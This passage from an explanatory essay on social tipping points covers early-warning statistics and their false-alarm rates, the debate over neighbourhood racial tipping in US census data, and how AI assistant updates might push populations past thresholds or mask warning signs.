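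According to the University of Exeter, electric cars' share of new car sales in Britain rose from 0.7 percent in 2019 to 16.5 percent in 2023. But a market where buyers strongly influence one another could produce the same warning signs and still change smoothly. Scheffer and colleagues note that similar signals, though weaker, may appear before a steep but continuous change.

### False alarms and missed jumps

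*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) measured how often early warning signs mislead. It used three records, one from a simulated population driven to collapse, one from water fleas in a laboratory, and one from Antarctic ice that recorded the climate leading up to the end of an ice age. For each record, Boettiger and Hastings fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then generated 500 artificial records from each model. The table shows how well rising variance distinguished the two sets of artificial records.

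| Record | Measurements | Approaching jumps detected, if 5% of stable systems raise a false alarm | False alarms, if 90% of approaching jumps must be detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 81% |
| Antarctic ice | 121 | 5% | 93% |

For the last two records, rising variance did about as well as guessing. A method that compared how well the two models fitted the data detected 61, 34 and 100 percent of approaching jumps at the same false-alarm rate. However, the artificial records came from those same models, an advantage the method would not have with a society, because nobody knows the right equations for one.

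False alarms are a bigger problem when tipping is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 communities are approaching a tipping point. If rising variance flagged 25 percent of those communities and 5 percent of the others, as in the simulated population, it would correctly flag five and wrongly flag 49, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) warns that a common score for detection methods can make them look more reliable than they are when tipping is rare.

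Looking back at known collapses can also make the warning signs seem more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated a stable population whose conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching. In 266 runs it died out anyway by chance, and in those runs variance and correlation were more likely to rise before the collapse than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance must first suffer an unusual run of losses, which looks like slow recovery. A researcher who studied only the collapses would conclude that the signs had predicted them. The vaccine study also began with a known outbreak, though its signs built up over several years, which a brief run of bad luck would not easily explain.

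Chance can also cause a jump with no warning. Krueger and colleagues distinguish slow changes that remove an equilibrium from random fluctuations that push a system out of one, and from changes too fast for the system to follow. The warning signs depend on the system approaching the tipping point slowly. Jumps caused by chance matter more for a town or workplace, where random events can move participation a long way, than for a large country.

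Social media posts may give poor warning of an approaching tipping point. Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026), in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, simulated epidemics and the posts people wrote about them, running 300 simulations for each kind and strength of noise. In one favourable case, the variance of reported infections rose before every outbreak, with a false-alarm rate of 26 percent. The variance of posts rose before 42 to 68 percent of outbreaks, depending on the noise, with false-alarm rates of 47 to 56 percent, which made it almost useless as a warning.

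They counted a rise in the indicators before the theoretical tipping point as a false alarm, because outbreaks usually began some time after that point. This standard was harsh, since theory predicts a rise by then, and some of the false alarms were arguably correct. But when the noise came from chance events affecting individuals, about 70 percent of outbreaks began before the tipping point, which left less time for a warning.

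Most social data are also too sparse. If a round of reactions takes a month, successive yearly surveys of the clustered population at a mean threshold of 25 would have a correlation of only about 0.02, because disturbances fade almost completely within a year. Monthly surveys could show the correlation rising from 0.17 to 0.72, but telling the two levels apart would take roughly 20 surveys at each, even without sampling error. When Pananos and colleagues grouped pro-vaccine tweets by week instead of by day, the correlation showed no trend or fell before the outbreak.

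### What AI could change

A company can update its assistant for all its users within days, so a population could pass its tipping point without approaching it slowly. Suppose the clustered population has a mean threshold of 27, and an update lowers everyone's threshold by 2.5 points. Until then, the recovery rate is steady at 0.63 and neither variance nor correlation is rising, but the update eliminates the low equilibrium. Scheffer and colleagues say that these warning signals cannot predict a shift caused by a fast, permanent change in conditions.

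There may still be time to react after the update. In this example, participation rises from 1.8 to about 4 percent in three rounds and then grows slowly, taking about 25 rounds to reach 14 percent. Withdrawing the update before then would return the population to its old level, though a larger nudge would leave less time to do so. Watching for behaviour that keeps growing after an update may therefore be more useful than waiting for critical slowing down.

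Companies could also use small updates to measure how sensitive a population is. A nudge of 0.1 points would raise participation by about 0.02 points if the mean threshold were 30, but by nearly 0.3 points if it were 25. To capture people's influence on one another, the company would have to give the update to whole communities rather than scattered users. Detecting a rise from 4 to 4.3 percent would take surveys of roughly 70,000 people both before and after the update. A company that can count its users' actions might have that much data, though many of the relevant actions happen elsewhere.

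Shared advice could also hide the usual signs of an approaching tipping point by making people act more alike. If millions of people ask the same assistant how to interpret the news, their reactions may vary less from day to day. Suppose this halves the typical size of disturbances while the mean threshold falls from 30 to 25. If people react in rounds, the variance falls by half, even though the recovery rate has dropped by two-thirds. The correlation between rounds still rises from 0.17 to 0.72, so it would be a safer indicator than the variance.

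The warning would also come later if advice made people's thresholds more alike. Krueger and colleagues compare Granovetter's model to a bundle of fibres under a growing load. If the fibres differ moderately in strength, small breaks become larger as the collapse approaches, but if they are nearly identical, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle without any earlier cascades. When a crowd is one point from tipping, its recovery rate has fallen to 0.45 if its thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 points, but only to 0.75 if the standard deviation is 4 points.

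People near one another tend to become more alike as a tipping point approaches, so comparing neighbours could give warning without long records. Phillips, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, tested such indicators on vaccine opinions in a simulated social network. But using the same AI assistant could make neighbours more alike even if they didn't influence one another, which would cause false alarms.

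Researchers do not seem to have tested any of these arguments on people who use AI. Financial markets offer a loose parallel, since Scheffer and colleagues note that some abrupt shifts follow unusual calm. Andreoni's groups would suit a direct test, because their members' preferences drifted slowly towards a new norm. Researchers could give half of such groups a shared AI adviser and see whether those groups' choices became steadier before they switched.

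## How good is the evidence that societies tip?

Early warnings of tipping points are useful only if societies tip. Laboratory groups have tipped when a committed minority reached about a quarter of the group, but the researchers paid participants to coordinate. The evidence from ordinary life is more mixed, even for residential neighbourhoods, where the idea began.

### Two readings of the same census

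In Schelling's model, each white resident stays in a neighbourhood as long as its white share is above some personal minimum. *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (Easterly, 2009) gives an example in which these minimums follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. The tipping point is then 86 percent white. A neighbourhood that starts slightly above that level becomes 99 percent white, while one that starts slightly below it eventually loses all its white residents, even though the typical one would have been content in a neighbourhood that was 75 percent white.

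Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for such tipping points in US census data from 1970 to 2000. The data covered 36,000 to 40,000 neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people in each decade, across more than 100 metropolitan areas. They counted everyone who was Hispanic or not white as a minority resident. For each city, they found the minority share at which a neighbourhood's white population grew at the citywide average rate. They treated this as the candidate tipping point and measured how far white population growth dropped at that share.

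A search like this can find a break where none exists. If a researcher tested 50 separate places in random data, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant, at least one would look significant 92 percent of the time. Card and colleagues therefore used two-thirds of each city's neighbourhoods to locate the tipping point and the remaining third to measure the drop.

The average tipping point was a minority share of about 12 percent in the 1970s and 14 percent in the 1990s. In neighbourhoods just past it, white population growth over the decade was lower than in those just below it, by 12 percent of the neighbourhood's initial population in the 1970s, 14 percent in the 1980s and 7 percent in the 1990s. Most cities fitted the pattern, though Pittsburgh in the 1980s showed a smooth curve with no break. Tipping points were also higher in cities where white residents gave more tolerant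 answers in surveys, which would be unlikely if the tipping points were statistical accidents. The difference in attitudes between San Diego and Memphis implies a tipping point about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego.

Easterly used the same census database and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-degree polynomial, relating the white share of 41,321 neighbourhoods in 1970 to the change in that share by 2000. If Schelling's model were right, neighbourhoods above the tipping point should have stayed mostly white, and those below it should have lost white residents. The table shows what Easterly's equation predicts.

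| White share in 1970 | Predicted change by 2000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | −16 points |
| 90% | −27 points |
| 80% | −28 points |
| 50% | −13 points |
| 30% | −9 points |

Mostly white neighbourhoods changed the most, and evenly mixed ones were relatively stable. When Easterly let the curve move up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, he found a tipping point only in Johnson City, Tennessee. The white share fell by at least 50 points in about a tenth of the neighbourhoods, but he thinks the main cause was white residents moving from central cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs.

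### How both could be right

The 2008 study measured the change in the white population as a percentage of the initial total population, while the other study measured the white share. If a suburb of 1,000 people, 950 of them white, gains 300 white residents, its white population grows by 30 percent of the initial total, but its white share rises only from 95 to 96 percent. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, repeated the 2008 analysis with the white share as the outcome, and the drops shrank from 12, 14 and 7 points to 3, 2 and 3. A smooth curve fitted to the white share could easily hide breaks that small.

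Easterly's curve would also blur breaks that occur at different minority shares in different cities. Card and colleagues' tipping points typically varied by nine or ten percentage points from city to city. If ten cities each had a sharp drop at a different share, a single curve through all their neighbourhoods would show a gentle slope. Letting the curve move up or down for each city doesn't solve this, because the curve keeps the same shape everywhere.

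The white share also fell almost everywhere, because the non-white population of these areas nearly tripled in 30 years while the white population grew by 15 percent. The average neighbourhood's white share fell by 18.5 points. It fell slightly less than that in all-white neighbourhoods and about nine points more in those that were 80 to 90 percent white. Card and colleagues compared neighbourhoods with their city's average, so they were looking for this kind of pattern. Their version of the model also allows the white share to fall gradually in neighbourhoods below the tipping point when more minority families want to move in.

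Easterly rightly points out, however, that a local break is necessary for Schelling's story but doesn't prove it. Suppose a third of white residents will stay only if the neighbourhood is at least 30 percent white, a third need 60 percent and a third need 90. The neighbourhood can settle at a white share of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. There are three tipping points, but a neighbourhood that tips from 100 percent falls only to 67 percent, where the remaining white residents are content to stay. Card and colleagues could have found real breaks of this modest kind.

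### People who left and people who never came

Davis and colleagues offer a less comfortable explanation for the 2008 result. They split the neighbourhoods into suburbs (fewer than 1,000 people per square kilometre) and denser city neighbourhoods. They then separated the city neighbourhoods within about two census tracts of a mostly minority area from those farther away.

| | All | City, near a minority area | City, farther away | Suburbs |
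|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at the tipping point, 1970s | 12.1 | 6.8 | 1.8 (not significant) | 13.8 |
| Drop at the tipping point, 1980s | 13.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 (not significant) | 19.6 |
| Drop at the tipping point, 1990s | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 (not significant) |
| Neighbourhoods whose white share fell by over 25 points, 1970s | 10.8% | 24.8% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

In the 1970s and 1980s, the largest drops were in the suburbs, where hardly any neighbourhood lost most of its white residents. White families were moving into new suburban housing and avoiding places with more minority residents, which Davis and colleagues call *biased white suburbanisation*. It is a response to race, but not a chain of departures in which each one prompts the next. Card and colleagues had noticed part of this, finding that new construction fell sharply past the tipping point.

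City neighbourhoods far from minority areas should be the cleanest test of Schelling's tipping model, because neither suburban growth nor nearby change confounds it. These neighbourhoods showed no detectable drop until the 1990s, when there was a small one. Most of the drastic change happened at the edges of minority areas. The drops there were real but averaged only about 5 points, too small to account for much of the change.

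Both sides also use the word "break" loosely. Card and colleagues said in advance that they would accept a steep slope as evidence of tipping, but smooth amplification also produces steep slopes, so a steep slope alone can't distinguish the two. When Davis and colleagues used a stricter method designed to detect true breaks, the drops were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Change at the edges of neighbourhood clusters does not rule out tipping. *Strong Spatial Spillovers Determine Neighborhood Shape and Neighborhood Change* (2026) models sorting by income among people who care about nearby neighbourhoods as well as their own. In the model, change concentrates at the borders of clusters, and neighbourhoods resist small changes but can shift rapidly from one equilibrium to another. Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) applied Card and colleagues' method to six cities in the 1930s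 and from 1970 to 2010, and found that white flight was strongest in the 1970s.

### Do friends influence one another, or only resemble one another?

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show even that people influence one another, because people choose friends who are already like them. Suppose half a town is keen on cycling, and 80 percent of that half cycle to work, compared with 20 percent of the other half. Each person draws 90 percent of their friends from their own half. Someone whose friend cycles to work then has a 64 percent chance of cycling too, compared with 36 percent for someone whose friend doesn't, although nobody has influenced anyone. A researcher who didn't know who was keen on cycling would probably conclude that the habit had spread from friend to friend.

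Comparing whole groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 30 percent of people take part in something in one town and 20 percent in another. If people ignore one another, those in the first town must be 10 points more inclined to take part. If each point of participation brings in another half point, a 5-point difference in private inclination is enough to produce the same gap, and if it brings in nine-tenths of a point, a 1-point difference is enough. The participation figures fit all three cases, but only in the last are the towns close to tipping. Economists call this the *reflection problem*, because each person is part of the crowd whose influence the researcher wants to measure. Card and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Charles Manski on these difficulties.

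The best reply is to find or create a change in other people's behaviour that is unrelated to a person's own inclinations. Centola created one in his online forum experiment by assigning people to networks at random. *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* (Bayer, Casey and colleagues, 2025) compared homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race next door with others who got one slightly farther along the same block. People on the same block share schools, prices and local news, so any difference in how often they moved should come from how close the new neighbour was. Both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move if the new neighbour was next door.

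In a study of mid-century American cities summarised by National Affairs, the construction of public housing was followed by large white departures from neighbourhoods whose initial Black share was in a plausible tipping range. This comes closer to testing a tipping point than most field evidence does, because the initial change came from outside the neighbourhood. But a housing project changes a neighbourhood's buildings, incomes and schools as well as its racial makeup, and the effects were largely confined to the project neighbourhoods.

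These designs answer the objection that social influence might be an illusion, but they don't show that it is strong enough to cause a jump. The influence that Bursztyn and colleagues measured in Riyadh was much too weak to cause one.

### Steep curves, chosen cases and small cascades

Steady causes can produce an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although writers often present this shape as the mark of a tipping point. Suppose each person will buy an electric car once the price falls below a personal limit, regardless of what anyone else does, and these limits follow a bell curve with a mean of £30,000 and a standard deviation of £5,000. If the price starts at £40,000 and falls by £2,500 a year, the share of people who have bought one rises from 2 percent to 16 percent after two years, 50 percent after four and 84 percent after six.

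The rapid rise in school segregation in the United States had a large outside cause. Caetano and Maheshri report in *Explaining Recent Trends in US School Segregation* that the share of public schools that were segregated and mostly minority roughly doubled between 2002 and 2018. They found that Hispanic immigration contributed more to this increase than any other cause, including parents' reactions to one another's choices.

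Defenders of tipping points can answer that the price of electric cars falls partly because people buy them. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) lists several such loops, including more charging points, better models, cheaper batteries and changing norms. This is a fair reply, but the loops have to be strong enough to keep sales rising on their own. One test would be to hold the outside cause constant. If the price in the example stopped falling at £35,000, sales would stop rising at 16 percent, whereas they would keep rising in a market that had passed a tipping point. The exact shape of a curve can also be informative, as in Michard and Bouchaud's work on births and phone sales.

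Cases chosen after the fact are a more serious problem. People remember Iran in 1979 because the Shah fell, and they look for the small event that set off the revolution. Similar events may have occurred in dozens of countries where nothing followed, and histories of revolutions would not mention them. Boettiger and Hastings found the same bias in simulated populations. When they looked only at the populations that collapsed, chance fluctuations looked like warnings.

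Researchers can avoid this bias by deciding in advance which cases to count. Card and colleagues included every neighbourhood that met their criteria, which is why Pittsburgh appears in their results. Andreoni and colleagues went further, using a threshold model that correctly predicted nearly every outcome in their laboratory groups. Nobody seems to have made comparable predictions for a real town or country and published the failures as well as the successes.

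Most things people share online spread very little, as sceptics also point out, and most of Notarmuzi and colleagues' hashtag bursts were small. This is poor evidence that people don't influence one another, because strong influence produces the same pattern. Suppose each person who shares a post prompts an average of 0.9 others to share it, with the number varying by chance. About 41 percent of posts would never get beyond the first person. Fewer than 2 percent would reach 100 people, but those few would account for about a third of all sharing.

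The small cascades do show that a single starting point rarely leads to anything large. A shared nudge works differently because it starts a very large number of cascades at once. In the same example, the average cascade reaches ten people, so a nudge that made 10,000 people share a post would produce about 100,000 shares, even though most of the cascades would die almost immediately. This is smooth amplification, and the total is easy to predict.

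### Is "tipping point" the right term?

The term "tipping point" has spread from mathematics, ecology and segregation research to climate policy, where some writers hope that social tipping points will speed up the shift away from fossil fuels. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) reviews the term's many definitions. Critics worry that vague language hinders research and action, and that policymakers can do little with a threshold nobody can locate. They also object to applying the term to changes that are merely fast or important.

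Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit and the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, defend the concept of a tipping point by narrowing it. They acknowledge its "conceptual overextension to phenomena lacking genuine tipping characteristics". Their definition requires self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold at which a small change in conditions has a large effect, and persistence, which makes the change hard to reverse. A change without all three may still be an important transition, but they would not call it a tipping point in the strict sense. They test for feedback as threshold models generally do, by checking whether one unit of change leads to at least one more.

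Tipping points are hard to locate because they usually depend on several conditions at once and move when any of them changes. Neighbourhoods seem to work this way. Blair's *Beyond Racial Attitudes* estimated tipping points for 38,000 neighbourhoods between 1970 and 2010. At first, a metropolitan area's average tipping point was more closely related to residents' racial attitudes than to the other places they could live, but over time this reversed. A fixed threshold for neighbourhoods would therefore have gone out of date even if it had once been right.

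The narrower definition is an improvement, but it makes most popular social examples harder to defend. Abrams and colleagues say that social scientists have paid close attention to feedback but less to thresholds and persistence. A threshold that moves with every other condition is easy to defend after a failed prediction, so researchers who propose one should state in advance which conditions matter and roughly where the threshold lies.

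### Testing Chicago in the 1970s

Strong evidence for a tipping point in society would show that the same conditions allow two different stable states, that the change is far larger than its cause, and that the old state does not return when the cause is removed. De Marzo and colleagues came close to showing all three in AI agents, rather than people, when they changed the agents' position on gender classification.

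Chicago is perhaps the most striking example in the research on neighbourhoods. Card and colleagues found a tipping point there at a minority share of 5.7 percent. White population growth during the 1970s was about 30 percentage points lower just above that level than just below it. The drop looks abrupt on their graph of averages for groups of similar neighbourhoods.

The drop looks much less clear when Davis and colleagues plot each neighbourhood separately. Below the tipping point, where the model predicts stability, changes in the white population ranged from a loss of nearly 100 percent to a gain of more than 300 percent. The fast-growing places were mostly thinly populated suburbs, and those with heavy losses were mostly dense city neighbourhoods. On a map, the neighbourhoods that lost the most white residents lie along the borders between white and minority areas. Much of the 30-point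 drop therefore comes from comparing suburbs under construction with established city districts, and a small difference in minority share probably did not cause all of it.

The evidence for two stable states is suggestive. Across more than 100 metropolitan areas, Davis and colleagues found a steep change in minority share at the borders of minority areas in every census from 1970 to 2000. The average share was 70 to 76 percent in the last neighbourhood inside the border and 19 to 29 percent in the first one outside, so neighbourhoods seem to bunch at the extremes. But conditions also differed across the border. Rents were roughly a quarter to a third higher just outside than inside, though the sorting itself may have caused some of that difference. A convincing test would need pairs of neighbourhoods with similar housing, incomes and locations that had settled at very different minority shares.

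American cities come closest to meeting the persistence condition. Easterly cites Gallup surveys in which the share of white people who said they would move if Black people came to their neighbourhood "in great numbers" fell from 73 percent in 1966 to 25 percent in 1997. Segregation did decline over much of this period, and the borders became less steep. Yet the interiors of the minority areas hardly changed between 1970 and 2000, and the areas themselves grew slightly. If white residents' attitudes had been the only cause of segregation, this would look like hysteresis. But housing discrimination and differences in income and wealth also continued, so the causes of segregation had weakened without disappearing. White residents may also have behaved differently from what they told pollsters.
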